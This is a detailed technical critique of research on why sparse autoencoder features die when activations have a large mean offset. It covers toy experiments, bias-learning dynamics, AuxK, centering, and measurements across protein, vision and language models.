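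Simon and colleagues checked the formulas by counting dead features in untrained SAEs on toy activations. The death rate rose with γ at every step, which gives a perfect rank correlation (Spearman's ρ of 1.0). But a rank correlation only compares orderings, so any rising curve would give the same result, even if it were wrong by 30 points throughout. The better evidence is that the measured dead-by-ReLU rates are close to $\Phi(-C/\gamma)$, and that the TopK rates closely follow their own predicted curve above γ ≈ 3.

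They repeated the check with four dictionary sizes and five values of $k$, and death rates rose with γ in all 20 combinations. The sweep can test more than this upward trend, because the two formulas make different predictions about the effect of $k$ and $n$. The dead-by-ReLU formula contains neither, so those rates should follow the same curve in every combination. The TopK rates should vary with $k/n$. At γ = 5, the formula gives 67% dead with 1,000 features and $k = 100$, but 99.3% with 10,000 features and $k = 5$. Simon and colleagues describe the initial death rate as a function of γ alone for both kinds of death, but for TopK this is true only when $k/n$ is fixed.

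When they fixed the mean and changed σ instead, the rates fell on the same curves, as the earlier scaling argument requires.

A simulation can still be useful when its data were built to meet the assumptions of a proof. Morris, White and Crowther (2019), in *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods*, list several uses of simulation, and two apply here. A simulation can check the algebra and code behind a mathematical result, and it can show whether a large-sample approximation is good enough at realistic sizes. The approximation here is for many dimensions rather than many samples, and the toy check shows that 50 or 100 dimensions are enough. It also shows where the fixed TopK threshold stops working, which the derivation does not determine.

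*How to check a simulation study* (White, Pham and colleagues, 2023) advises including settings whose answers are already known. This toy data has several. With almost no offset, almost no features should be dead-by-ReLU. With a huge offset, half the features should be dead-by-ReLU, and all but $k$ should be dead under TopK. The measured rates level off near these limits, so a gross coding error is unlikely.

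Simon and colleagues write that the synthetic experiments "establish causality". This is fair within the toy data, where only the offset changes along the curve. For an untrained SAE, however, the derivation had already shown that an offset of this size kills features in any data that meet its assumptions, so counting the dead features just confirms the arithmetic. More toy data of the same kind can't show whether the activations of real networks meet those assumptions.

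Morris and colleagues distinguish between simulations that show a method works and simulations designed to break it. The toy sweeps are the first kind. They vary the offset, the spread, the dictionary size and $k$, all of which leave the signal normal and the variance evenly spread. Trying to break the formula would mean drawing the coefficients from a heavy-tailed distribution or putting most of the variance into three or four directions. Simon and colleagues rely on real activations for those cases.

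The toy data depart slightly from the assumptions. The activations are nearly equal in length only because of the offset. After the mean is subtracted, their length is about 3.1 and varies by roughly a quarter from sample to sample, because the five active coefficients are sometimes all small and sometimes all large. The signal is therefore a mixture of distributions with different widths, and its tails are somewhat heavier than those of a normal distribution. Its standard deviation also differs between features, by about 7%. (These estimates follow from the recipe for the data and aren't in the paper.)

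Neither departure should matter much at high γ. If the tails were heavy enough for the largest of 100,000 signals to reach 5.5 standard deviations instead of 4.26, the predicted dead-by-ReLU rate at γ = 20 would drop from 41.6% to 39.2%, which would be hard to see on a plot. At γ = 5 the rate would drop from 19.7% to 13.6%. So the close fit at the top of the toy range is weak evidence that the signals are normal, and moderate values of γ are a better test.

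All of these rates are for an SAE before its first training step. After that step, the biases are no longer zero and the encoder rows of the live features are no longer random, so the formula can't predict how many features will be dead at the end of training. AlphaFold3's γ of about 15 corresponds to 98.4% of features dead at the start, while the 72% that Simon and colleagues report for it was measured after training.

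## Toy experiments on how dead features revive

An SAE can in principle learn to undo an offset, because its encoder subtracts a trainable bias $b$ from every activation. If $b$ reaches the activation mean, every shift disappears. In his practical guide to training SAEs, Sam Stevens tells readers not to worry about subtracting the mean because the model can learn it. If that works in practice, the death rates of an untrained SAE hardly matter. Simon and colleagues tested this by training SAEs on toy activations for up to two million steps, or about 8 billion examples.

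At low γ, the dead features recovered within a few hundred thousand steps, but at γ of 30 or more, 75–90% of features were still dead after two million steps, and the curves had leveled off. For comparison, the SAEs trained on real networks in the same study run for 100,000 steps by default.

These runs probably use the small default dictionary of 100 features with $k = 5$. At γ = 2, about 25% of features start out positive on some input but never in the top $k$. The formula for an untrained SAE gives about 30% for the default dictionary and about 60% for one with 8,192 features and $k = 64$. If the runs do use the default dictionary, a death rate of 75–90% leaves only 10 to 25 live features for 100 true ones.

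### Which parameters can still change

A dead feature's own weights and encoder bias get zero gradient, so the only parameter that can still change its pre-activation is the bias $b$, which all features share.

In the toy data at γ = 20, the signal adds at most about 1.9 to a feature's shift. A feature with a shift of +5 therefore reaches about 7 on its best input, and one with a shift of −5 reaches about −3. With the default dictionary, a feature's value has to exceed about 15 to get into the top five. The first feature is dead-by-TopK, and it can revive without changing if the live features' values drop below 7. The second is dead-by-ReLU. Its value has to exceed zero regardless of the other features, so only a change in $b$ can help it.

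Simon and colleagues tested this at γ = 20 by training one group of SAEs normally, one with $b$ frozen at its starting value and one with AuxK, using ten random seeds. They plotted the two kinds of death separately, so the dead-by-TopK count excludes features that are also dead-by-ReLU. That count dropped steeply at around 100,000 steps, and these features had revived by about 200,000 steps in all three groups. With normal training, the dead-by-ReLU count fell slowly over the remaining 1.8 million steps and didn't quite reach zero. With $b$ frozen, the features that started out dead-by-ReLU never revived. In plots of individual features, their highest pre-activations stayed flat throughout training.

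The flat lines follow from the gradient argument, so they mainly confirm that the code matches the equations. The dead-by-TopK result is more informative. A moving bias could also have changed the ranking and brought these features into the top k, but they revived on the same schedule without it.

### Why the bias learns slowly

At γ of 5 or less, the bias reached about 99% of the mean within 200,000 steps. After two million steps, it had reached about 90% at γ ≈ 20 and only 50–70% at γ of 30 or more.

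Getting halfway to the mean revives surprisingly few features. A feature that has been dead-by-ReLU since the start still has its original random encoder row, so the formula for an untrained SAE still applies to it, with a smaller offset. If the bias has covered a fraction $f$ of the distance, the share of all features that were born dead-by-ReLU and still are is

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{C}{(1-f)\,\gamma}\right)$$

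Simon and colleagues don't make this calculation, but it follows from theirs if the bias moves straight toward the mean. With their $C$ of 4.26 it gives:

| γ | At the start | Bias at 50% of the mean | Bias at 70% | Bias at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 19.7% | 4.4% | 0.2% | 0% |
| 20 | 41.6% | 33.5% | 23.9% | 1.7% |
| 30 | 44.4% | 38.8% | 31.8% | 7.8% |
| 50 | 46.6% | 43.2% | 38.8% | 19.7% |

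At γ = 50, a bias that has covered half the distance to its target still leaves an effective γ of 25, which is high enough to keep features dead. Most of the revival happens when the bias is close to its target, and at high γ it doesn't get that close in two million steps. This explains the plateau better than slow learning alone, since one might expect a bias that has covered 50–70% of the distance to have produced more than half of the revival.

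Simon and colleagues give two reasons for the delay. The first is that a larger offset requires a larger change in the bias but not in the features' weights. Suppose a single feature points along the outlier coordinate and has to reproduce an offset of 63. Its input on that coordinate is 63, so an encoder weight of 1 is enough, as it would be for an offset of 630. The bias has to change by the full 63 or 630.

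The second reason is that the features compete with the bias to supply the offset. The reconstruction error pushes the bias toward the mean only while the offset is missing from the reconstruction. The features learn to supply it within about the first 100,000 steps, and after that the error no longer points consistently in one direction. When Simon and colleagues froze all the weights at γ = 20 and trained only the bias, it reached about 99% of the mean in about 120,000 steps, compared with only about 87% after a million steps when the features trained too.

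This experiment shows that the bias isn't simply too slow to cover the distance, at least at γ = 20. It also suggests that competition is the bigger obstacle at higher γ. If a bias alone needs 120,000 steps at γ = 20 and the time grows in proportion to the offset, it would need about 300,000 at γ = 50, but the actual bias was still far from the mean after two million steps. The paper doesn't report how much of the delay each reason accounts for. A bias-only run at γ = 50 would answer that.

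The slow bias might also come from the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. To test this, Simon and colleagues repeated the experiment with SignSGD, which moves every parameter by the same amount at each step and uses the gradient only to choose the direction. They held γ at 20 and varied the length of the offset. The features captured the mean within a few thousand steps at every length. After a million steps, the bias had moved about 60% of the way to its target when the offset was 10, but had barely moved relative to the target when the offset was 200 or more. These results are consistent, since a bias that moved by 6 would cover 60% of a distance of 10 but only 3% of a distance of 200.

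The SignSGD runs rule out the possibility that the bias is slow because its gradients are smaller than those of the weights. Simon and colleagues conclude that the asymmetry is "structural, not an optimizer artifact". That is slightly too strong, because SignSGD and Adam both limit how far a parameter can move in one step. In plain gradient descent, a larger offset would produce a larger initial error and so a larger step for the bias, and the effect of the offset's length might be quite different. This may not matter much in practice, since according to Stevens basically everyone uses Adam.

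They also measured the gradients directly at the start of training and found that the ratio of the encoder weights' gradient to the encoder bias's gradient grew linearly with the offset. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the chain rule guarantees a linear relationship by making the gradient of an encoder weight equal to the gradient of that feature's encoder bias times the input. The measurement also used the gradient of $b_{\text{enc}}$, but $b$ is the parameter that has to learn the mean.

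### How training kills live features

At γ = 20, the dead-by-ReLU count rose as the dead-by-TopK count fell. Simon and colleagues call this collateral death and attribute it to how the features learn the mean.

At the start of training, the few features most closely aligned with the mean are in the top $k$ on every input, and they learn to reproduce the offset. Their decoder columns have a fixed length of 1, so they can reproduce more of the offset only by increasing their outputs, which raises the threshold for other features to enter the top $k$. Once these features reproduce the whole offset, their outputs shrink and the threshold falls, so other features enter the top $k$ and begin to receive gradient. But the updates that shrink the outputs also push some features below zero on every input, and those features stop receiving gradient.

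It isn't entirely clear why the outputs shrink. In one passage, Simon and colleagues say they shrink as the bias takes over the offset, but the bar collapsed on the same timescale when the bias was frozen. Perhaps five features share the offset at first and then one takes on most of it, which would lower the fifth-largest value even though the total stays the same.

The ratio of the rise in dead-by-ReLU features to the fall in dead-by-TopK features during the collapse shows how collateral death varies with γ. The ratio was 0.04 at γ = 2 and slightly negative (−0.03) at γ = 8, where a few dead-by-ReLU features revived. At γ = 14, the dead-by-TopK share fell by 52 points while the dead-by-ReLU share rose by 15, a ratio of 0.29. The ratio was 0.50 at γ = 20 and about 1 at γ = 30, where a fall of 32 points came with a rise of 31. Tracking only the total number of dead features would miss this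 last change, because the total barely changed while about a third of the dictionary moved from one kind of death to the other.

In the frozen-bias experiment at γ = 20, the dead-by-ReLU count rose by one for every two features that left the dead-by-TopK count, so the fall in the dead-by-TopK count doesn't mean that all of those features became useful.

Most of the features behind the 31-point rise must have started dead-by-TopK, because at γ = 30 the formula leaves only about 7% of the default dictionary alive before training. With the bias frozen, such a feature can change only after it enters the top k and gets its first gradient, and it is soon pushed below zero. A trainable bias can also push a feature down directly.

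The bias can make these deaths worse. Suppose a feature with a shift of +5 has learned an encoder bias of −8 during the collapse, so that its average pre-activation is −3. As $b$ approaches the mean, the shift shrinks toward zero and the pre-activation sinks toward −8. The same movement helps a feature that started with a negative shift, because it raises the pre-activation. In Simon and colleagues' plots of individual features at γ = 20, features that die during the collapse keep sinking under normal training but stay close to zero when the bias is frozen. They describe these features as slow to revive, but if the numbers in a real run are like those in this example, the bias wouldn't revive them even after fully learning the mean.

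The learning rate also affects how many features die this way. Low rates make the collapse more gradual and reduce collateral death, while high rates can push features below zero in a single large step. Simon and colleagues found the increase with γ at every learning rate they tried, and they saw the same sequence of collapse and collateral death in three real networks.

### Where AuxK helps

AuxK, the extra loss from Gao and colleagues, trains dead features to reconstruct what the live ones miss. But Simon and colleagues apply ReLU before that reconstruction, so a feature with a negative pre-activation contributes nothing to it and gets no gradient from AuxK. The loss can therefore directly help only dead-by-TopK features.

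At γ = 20, AuxK made little difference to how quickly dead-by-TopK features revived. Its most visible effect was to prevent the early-training spike in the dead-by-ReLU count. These results seem at first to be the opposite of what one would expect.

AuxK gives dead-by-TopK features a gradient during the collapse, which helps them settle above zero. This prevents new dead-by-ReLU features but doesn't revive the old ones. Simon and colleagues found that the bias approached the mean at practically the same speed with and without AuxK at each of five values of γ from 8 to 50. At γ = 20, the spike disappears with AuxK, but the slow decline that follows is no faster than without it.

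AuxK's protection fails at high γ. The collateral ratio stays near zero up to γ = 20, then rises sharply to about 1 at γ = 30, the same as without AuxK. Simon and colleagues say that by then the bar drops too steeply for AuxK to hold features above zero.

They also offer a second explanation for why AuxK stops helping: at γ of 30 or more, most dead-by-ReLU features were born dead, so preventing collateral death addresses a shrinking part of the problem. Their own numbers don't obviously support this, because just after the collapse, collateral death accounts for a larger share of dead-by-ReLU features at γ = 30 than at γ = 14. At γ = 14, it adds 15 percentage points to the 38% that are dead-by-ReLU at the start according to the formula, or about 28% of the total. At γ = 30, it adds 31 points to 44%, or about 41% of the total. The explanation could still be right for the end of training, because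 the bias has time to revive the features that were born dead at γ = 14 but not at γ = 30. The direct measurement of the collateral ratio is much better evidence than the argument about shares.

One result at γ = 40 is hard to reconcile with any of this. Simon and colleagues report that an SAE with AuxK eventually reached nearly as few dead features as one whose bias started at the activations' typical value, after a collapse at around 800,000 steps. At this γ, about 46% of features should start out dead-by-ReLU. AuxK gives them no gradient and doesn't make the bias move faster, and a bias at 50–70% of the mean would leave most of them dead. Yet in a separate sweep over learning rates, also at γ = 40, more than 84% of features stayed dead with AuxK at every rate but the highest. The sweep used 8,192 features and $k = 64$, and the first run may have used the smaller default, but that wouldn't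 explain how features with no gradient came back. Training with AuxK and a frozen bias, which none of the three groups at γ = 20 did, would show whether AuxK can revive these features in some other way.

### Starting the bias at the mean

If the problem is that the bias takes too long to reach the mean, one fix is to start it there. Simon and colleagues did this at γ = 40 by initializing the bias to the geometric median, which is nearly the same as the mean on toy data. Almost no features were dead at any point in training, and reconstruction error was ten times lower than for the ordinary SAE, which hadn't recovered after two million steps. The SAE with the new initialization also learned the right features, with an MMCS of 0.97 compared with 0.38 for the ordinary SAE.

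This shows that nothing about the toy data except the offset prevents an SAE from learning it. The planted directions overlap quite a lot, but that alone does not make TopK waste part of the dictionary.

However, centering adds little as a test of the offset explanation on toy data. Adding a constant to every activation and the same constant to the starting bias leaves $x - b$ unchanged. The reconstruction moves by the same constant as its target, so the error and all the gradients are also unchanged. A centered SAE at γ = 40 therefore trains exactly as an SAE would on data with practically no offset. Its 0.97 is the score for the easy end of the γ range, and it would have been the same at γ = 400. Real activations are a proper test because nobody knows in advance what an SAE would learn from them without the offset.

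The learning-rate sweep also tests whether the ordinary SAE failed only because its learning rate was badly chosen. Over two orders of magnitude, the ordinary SAE had more than 84% dead features at every rate except the highest. The centered SAE had fewer than 6% dead features and scored at least 0.98 at every rate. The difference in dead features is more striking than the difference in scores, because a dictionary of 8,192 random directions would already score about 0.5.

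The exception at the highest learning rate fits the slow-bias explanation, because larger steps bring the bias to the mean sooner. But elsewhere in their appendix, Simon and colleagues cite the same plot as evidence that high learning rates cause death. They write that the share of dead features rises from near zero to over 90% whether or not the data were centered. This contradicts the plot's caption, according to which the share stays below 6% in the centered SAEs at every learning rate. Until someone repeats the sweep, it is safer to rely on it only for the contrast between centered and ordinary SAEs.

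Simon and colleagues also tested layer normalization with $\sqrt{d}$ rescaling, which bears on the advice to let the model learn the mean. Stevens recommends scaling activations so that their average length is $\sqrt{d}$, and this method gives each activation that length. In the toy data at γ = 40, by a rough estimate, it shrinks the offset from about 125 to about 7 and leaves γ the same. The bias then has a much shorter distance to travel, so recovery should be faster. But Simon and colleagues report that the method didn't resolve death and made the match with the planted features worse. This result makes more sense if the main obstacle is competition from the features, which a smaller offset doesn't remove, than if it is distance.

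### Geometry or training dynamics

Simon and colleagues call dead features in high-γ networks "a geometry problem, not a training dynamics problem". They go further in their summary for general readers on the conference website, writing that outlier dimensions leave most features "locked into permanent inactivity before training even starts".

Their toy results contradict the description of dead features as "permanent". At γ = 5, the formula predicts that about 79% of the default dictionary is dead before training, yet runs at low γ recover. Even at γ = 20, where over 90% of features start out dead, most of those that start dead-by-ReLU revive if training continues for two million steps. At γ = 30, roughly two in five of the features that are dead-by-ReLU after the collapse became so during training.

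The geometry isn't sufficient either. With γ fixed at 40, changing only the starting value of $b$ takes the SAE from mostly dead to almost entirely alive, even though the activations are the same. So the cause is a mismatch between the activations and an SAE whose biases start at zero, together with an optimizer that corrects it too slowly. This doesn't make training dynamics irrelevant to how many features are dead at the end, but calling it a geometry problem is reasonable as a contrast with the gradual death that Simon and colleagues had expected. The label is also a useful guide to what to fix, since moving the bias to the mean works better than trying to revive stuck features directly.

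Elsewhere in the paper, they claim more cautiously that no amount of training repairs the damage "within practical compute budgets". This is an empirical claim about speed, which the toy data can't establish for real networks. The step counts depend on the offset's absolute length, the learning rate and the number of coordinates that share the offset. The toy data's single outlier coordinate may exaggerate the delay, but real activations can have far larger offsets in absolute terms, which could lengthen it.

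A further toy experiment could separate the two contributions. It would train an ordinary SAE at γ = 40 until the number of dead features levels off, then set $b$ to the mean and change nothing else. Features that were dead-by-ReLU at initialization would immediately have positive pre-activations on about half the inputs, because their encoder rows and encoder biases haven't changed since then. Any features whose pre-activations were still negative on every input would be dead because of how training had changed them.

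## Measuring real models: does outlier severity predict death?

Toy activations meet the derivation's assumptions almost by construction, but real activations may not. To see how much this matters, Simon and colleagues measured γ on 454 layers from 19 trained networks and counted the dead features in an untrained SAE on each layer. γ had a rank correlation (Spearman's ρ) of 0.82 with the share of dead-by-ReLU features and 0.89 with the share of dead-by-TopK features, which include the dead-by-ReLU ones.

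| Domain | Networks | Layers | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 5 | 87 | Web pages (OpenWebText) |
| Images | 5 | 121 | Small photographs (CIFAR-10) |
| Proteins | 8 | 215 | Protein sequences (mostly Swiss-Prot) |
| Genomes | 1 | 31 | DNA sequences (European Nucleotide Archive) |

The protein row includes gLM2, a genomic model run on protein sequences. Nearly half the layers come from protein models and fewer than one in five from language models. AlphaFold3, the paper's most striking case of feature death, contributes one layer.

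The survey ran each network on only one data set, so it can't separate the network's effect on γ from that of its inputs. CIFAR-10 has only ten kinds of object, so activations probably vary less on it than on a broader set, which would raise γ for the image models.

### What the correlations leave open

By a rough conversion, a correlation of 0.82 means that in a random pair of these layers, the one with the larger γ has more dead-by-ReLU features about four times in five. For dead-by-TopK features, it's about six times in seven. As with the toy data, these figures depend only on how the layers rank, not on how large their death rates are.

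Simon and colleagues' plot gives better evidence about the rates, because most of its dead-by-ReLU points lie close to the theoretical curve, which has no free parameters. The lower correlation for dead-by-ReLU may partly come from ties. In an SAE with 8,192 features, the formula predicts less than one dead-by-ReLU feature at any γ below about 1.1, so γ can't rank the layers in that range.

The 454 layers are also far from independent. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running vector, the residual stream, so a large constant in one layer usually carries over into the next. The 19 networks also belong to only about a dozen families, and three of them are different sizes of ESM2. A correlation of 0.8 across a dozen independent cases would still be unlikely to arise by chance, so this dependence casts more doubt on the correlation's second decimal place than on the overall trend.

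The pooled correlations mostly compare layers from different networks, which make up about 94% of the possible pairs. This is a bigger problem for anyone choosing a layer, because γ could correlate well with death overall and still be useless for ranking the layers of one network. Simon and colleagues write that the relationship also holds within model families, but they don't give a correlation for each network.

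### Normalizing tokens before measuring γ

The only within-network correlation reported has the wrong sign. In DINOv3-7B, a vision model, layers with higher γ had fewer dead features (ρ = −0.61) when γ was computed on the raw activations. This happened because the activation vectors in this network vary widely in length from token to token.

Suppose every token has a first coordinate of 10 and a second coordinate of 1 or −1, equally often. The mean has length 10 and the standard deviations have length 1, so γ is 10. If half the tokens are then multiplied by nine, their first coordinate becomes 90. Across all tokens, that coordinate now has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 40, and γ falls to about 1.2. The same features are dead in an untrained SAE before and after this change, because rescaling a token doesn't change the signs or ranking of its pre-activations. But the formula predicts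 that about a third of features are dead-by-ReLU when γ is 10, and 0.03% when it is 1.2.

Simon and colleagues therefore apply LayerNorm, a standard operation that gives every token's activation vector the same length, before they measure γ. They still train the SAEs on the original activations. Normalization raises γ in DINOv3-7B by a median factor of 5.3, and by a factor of 16.9 in one layer. These lengths vary most in the layers with the worst outliers, which is why ranking the layers by raw γ put them in reverse order.

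A correction that turns a contrary result into a supporting one deserves some suspicion. Token length can't affect which features start out dead, so the argument for this correction doesn't depend on what the survey found. But Simon and colleagues don't report the corrected correlation for DINOv3-7B, or the pooled correlations without the correction, so it isn't clear how much the 0.82 and 0.89 depend on it.

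The correction also raises γ in language models, by a median factor of 2.5 in GPT-2 and 4.3 in ModernBERT-Large. In ESM3 and AlphaFold3, the median factor is only 1.1. Anyone who computes γ on a language model's raw activations is likely to underestimate it.

### Rare inputs that keep features alive

The second difficulty is that the formula assumes signals are normally distributed, which puts the largest of 100,000 signals about 4.3 standard deviations above the mean. In some layers of ESM3 and ESM2-650M, with γ between about 5 and 15, Simon and colleagues found 5–15% fewer dead-by-ReLU features than the formula predicts.

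They traced the shortfall to heavy tails, meaning extreme values occur more often than in a normal distribution. They drew 5,000 random feature directions and recorded the largest signal along each. In ESM3, the typical maximum was close to the predicted 4.3 standard deviations in layer 8, but it was 8.0 in layer 29. A feature with a shift of −6 standard deviations is therefore dead in layer 8 and alive in layer 29.

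The formula's error grows as the tails get heavier. Excess kurtosis measures how often extreme values occur, and it's zero for a normal distribution. The formula was accurate to within 1% in layers with an excess kurtosis near zero, but it overpredicted death by 5–9% in layers above 0.5. Across the layers of ESM3, kurtosis and the formula's error correlated at −0.78 (negative because overprediction counts as a negative error). The kurtosis of the raw coordinates also predicts that of the random projections almost perfectly, so a researcher can check for the problem with one pass over the activations.

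Simon and colleagues consider the formula accurate when excess kurtosis is below about 0.3, as it is in most of their layers, and a useful upper bound elsewhere. The features that heavy tails keep from dying may not be very useful at first, because a feature that fires on one input in 100,000 is only technically alive, though it can still learn.

### Predicted and reported death rates

For the high-γ layers that Simon and colleagues discuss individually, we can compare the formula's predictions with the share of features that were dead before training. The predictions below use their standard SAE, with $k = 64$ and 8,192 features.

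| Activations | γ | Predicted dead at the start | Reported dead at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold3 | about 15 | 98.4% | 98–99% |
| ESM3, layer 9 | about 15 | 98.4% | about 98% |
| ESM3, layer 24 | about 8 | 97.0% | 83%, if the figure belongs to this layer |

The agreement in the first two rows is weak evidence, because the TopK curve is nearly flat there. Any γ between 10 and 30 would give a prediction between 97.7% and 98.9%. The dead-by-ReLU rate is more sensitive, rising from 33% to 44% over the same range, but it isn't reported for these layers.

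The 83% in the last row is probably a mistake. In their introduction, Simon and colleagues write that 83% of ESM3's features are dead at initialization, without naming the layer. Their main ESM3 experiments use layer 24, for which the formula predicts 97%. Layer 24 is in the heavy-tailed part of the network, but heavy tails don't obviously explain the gap. Even if the layer's largest signals reached 8 standard deviations, a rough calculation gives 92%. An appendix gives 83% as the death rate of layer 9 after training. The introduction most likely mislabels that number as the rate at initialization, so it shouldn't count for or against the formula.

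### Recovery on real activations

The survey's death rates are all for untrained SAEs. To find out whether training proceeds as it does on toy data, Simon and colleagues tracked SAEs during training on three sets of high-γ activations, from AlphaFold3, layer 30 of ESM3, and layer 37 of the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5. The resulting curves show the two kinds of death separately, so dead-by-TopK no longer includes dead-by-ReLU.

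All three networks showed the same collapse as the toy runs, followed by a plateau. In Stable Diffusion, the dead-by-TopK share fell by 79 percentage points while the dead-by-ReLU share rose by 76, which is close to the one-for-one exchange in the toy data at γ = 30. This is good evidence that collateral death also occurs with real activations, but we can't tell how common it is from three networks picked for their high γ.

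The bias moved toward the mean much more slowly than in the toy runs. After 100,000 steps, it had covered less than 0.3% of the distance in all three networks. On toy data, it covered at least half the distance in two million steps, even at the highest γ.

For AlphaFold3, distance alone is enough to keep the bias from reaching the mean in time. The mean has a length of about 80,000 before normalization. Under Adam, a parameter moves by roughly the learning rate at most in each step, and the highest rate that Simon and colleagues tried was 0.001, so one coordinate of the bias can move by only about 100 in 100,000 steps. If the whole offset were in one coordinate, the bias would need 80 million steps to reach it. If the offset were spread evenly over all 384 coordinates, the bias would still need about 4 million. In the toy data at γ = 20, by contrast, the main obstacle was competition from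 the features.

Layer 9 of ESM3 has about the same γ as AlphaFold3 and starts with about the same share of dead features, but its mean vector has a length of about 500, 160 times shorter than AlphaFold3's. After the same amount of training, 83% of features were dead on ESM3 and 98% on AlphaFold3. So γ doesn't determine how fast features recover, as the toy runs with different offsets at a fixed γ had already suggested.

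The two networks also differ in many other ways, and the AlphaFold3 figure is uncertain. The main death rate Simon and colleagues report for a trained SAE on AlphaFold3 is 72%, and they don't reconcile it with the 98% in this comparison. The runs may have differed in length, learning rate or the use of AuxK. A cleaner test would divide every AlphaFold3 activation by 160 and train again with the same settings. This would make the two means equally long without changing γ.

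### The evidence from language models

The survey's 87 language layers come from GPT-2, two sizes of Pythia and two sizes of ModernBERT, a model that fills in missing words instead of generating text. None has much more than 400 million parameters. Simon and colleagues report that they could train SAEs with no dead features on all the language models in their suite. But they list a layer for training experiments for only three of the five, so the claim seems to be based on one middle layer each of GPT-2, Pythia-410M and ModernBERT-Large.

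Some language model layers do start with many dead features. The highest initial rate they list is 67.5%, in layer 5 of the smaller ModernBERT, and the last GPT-2 layer they tested has 32.7%. These rates don't require a large offset. The TopK formula reaches 67.5% at a γ of about 2, where it predicts that only 2% of features are dead-by-ReLU. The other dead features just fail to make the top $k$, and on toy data such features revived quickly at this γ.

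In small language models γ tends to be low, and an SAE on a middle layer can end up with no dead features, as the offset account predicts. None of the language models measured has a γ like AlphaFold3's, so this evidence can't show what would happen in one that did, or whether large language models do. Extrapolating from size would be risky in either direction, since the protein model ESM2-35M has half as many parameters as the smallest Pythia, but 82% of features start out dead in its first layer.

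### Offsets and dead features in large language models

Nobody appears to have published a replication or rebuttal of the survey between May and early October 2026. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, a separate 2026 study, includes experiments on language models' residual streams, but it offers another explanation for dead features and doesn't test γ. The most relevant evidence on large models comes from research with other aims.

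Large language models have coordinates that are large on nearly every token. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports them in Qwen3-235B, Qwen3-Next, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-OSS, and calls them residual sinks. In Qwen3-Next, coordinate 1572 is consistently larger than all the others, even though no activation in the network exceeds 38.5. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) describes two such coordinates in Qwen2.5-Omni, which handles several kinds of input besides text.

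These coordinates fit the description of outlier dimensions, but their existence doesn't determine γ. Qiu and colleagues ranked coordinates by average absolute value. A coordinate that is always 50 and one that alternates between 50 and −50 have the same average absolute value, but only the first has a mean that is large relative to its variation. Even a true outlier dimension gives a low γ if the combined variation of the other few thousand coordinates is large enough.

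Qiu and colleagues' explanation of the large values suggests that SAEs will continue to encounter them. Before each transformer block, a normalization step divides the residual stream by its overall size. A large constant in one coordinate increases that size and so shrinks the other coordinates. The network then multiplies the constant by a tiny weight, as low as 0.004 in one of their models, so later computations hardly use it. An SAE trained on the residual stream receives the constant before this scaling and has to reconstruct it at full size. Developers can't simply remove the large values, because training diverged when Qiu and colleagues capped activations at 100 in a standard model. Adding a learned gate after each normalization step did reduce the values without hurting performance, and models built that way might have a lower γ.

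A measurement closer to γ comes from Cao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse and Blessing of Mean Bias in FP4-Quantized LLM Training*. They tracked the length of the activation mean divided by the root-mean-square length of the activations, which they call $R$. Since the mean square length is $\lVert\mu\rVert^2 + \lVert\sigma\rVert^2$, this converts directly:

$$\gamma = \frac{R}{\sqrt{1 - R^2}}$$

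An $R$ of 0.7 corresponds to a γ of about 1, an $R$ of 0.9 to about 2, and an $R$ of 0.99 to about 7. This conversion gives γ for raw activations, so it's probably too low wherever token activations vary in length. In a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, $R$ generally rose during training, most in the early and middle layers.

Cao and colleagues also found that subtracting the mean brought the values of individual coordinates much closer to a normal distribution. This is encouraging for the death-rate formula, because the tails of the coordinates closely matched those of the projections in the protein models. But the result comes from one small model, and the formula depends on the rarest inputs. A distribution that looks normal can still have tails that are too heavy.

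The largest recent set of SAEs suggests that the offsets in large models needn't kill features. For *Qwen-Scope* (2026), the Qwen Team trained TopK SAEs on every layer of seven Qwen models with 1.7 to 35 billion parameters. The models have 272 layers in total, three times as many language layers as in the survey. By the end of training, almost all the SAEs had a "negligible number of dead features", though the team doesn't give a figure. The team used AuxK and filtered out activations of extreme length, which came mostly from the first token of a sequence. It doesn't list mean-centering among its measures, but it doesn't give the bias's starting value either.

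This result is compatible with the offset account. On toy data, AuxK prevented most collateral death up to a γ of about 20, so AuxK might be enough for these models if their γ is moderate. But the result is evidence that SAEs on large language models won't fail the way those on AlphaFold3 do, at least when researchers use the standard remedies.

High death rates still occur in SAEs on language models, for reasons that may be unrelated to an offset. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) reports that 29% of features were dead in an SAE with $k = 64$ on text embeddings from Gemini, compared with 5% in an SAE on embeddings from a model called BGE, which had a dictionary a third of the size. Raising $k$ to 256 cut the Gemini figure to 4%, and adding an auxiliary loss like AuxK at $k = 64$ cut the number of dead features from 2,713 to 38. Since AuxK gives no gradient to a feature that is negative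 on every input, most of these features were probably positive on some inputs but never large enough to be in the top $k$.

*WriteSAE* (2026) reports far higher rates, with 84–94% of features dead even though training periodically resets inactive ones. Its SAEs reconstruct the recurrent state instead of the residual stream. The recurrent state is a memory that some language models update as they process text. Measuring γ there could show whether the offset account extends to a part of language models where many features die.

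## Removing the offset in real models, and the deaths that remain

The survey compared layers that differ in many ways besides γ, so the correlations it found might be explained by some other property that tends to occur with a large offset. Centering is a stronger test because it compares a layer with itself. Simon and colleagues train SAEs of the same design on the same activations, changing only the starting value of the bias $b$ from zero to the activations' typical value. This brings every feature's shift close to zero, while the SAE still has to reconstruct the original activations.

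Centering must eliminate dead-by-ReLU features, because a feature with no shift is positive on roughly half its inputs. Whether these features then reach the top $k$ is an open question. If all 8,192 features are equally likely to rank in the top 64, each should do so about 780 times in 100,000 inputs, and practically none should be dead. If something else about the activations favors a few features, many others will stay dead after centering.

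### Death rates with and without the offset

In AlphaFold3, centering cut the share of features that were dead before training from 98% to under 5%. In 14 of the 19 networks Simon and colleagues report on, no layer had more than 2.3% of its features dead after centering.

The benefit of centering also lasted through training. On layer 24 of ESM3, about 75% of an ordinary SAE's features were dead at the end, compared with about 25% with AuxK. With centering, the share stayed near zero throughout.

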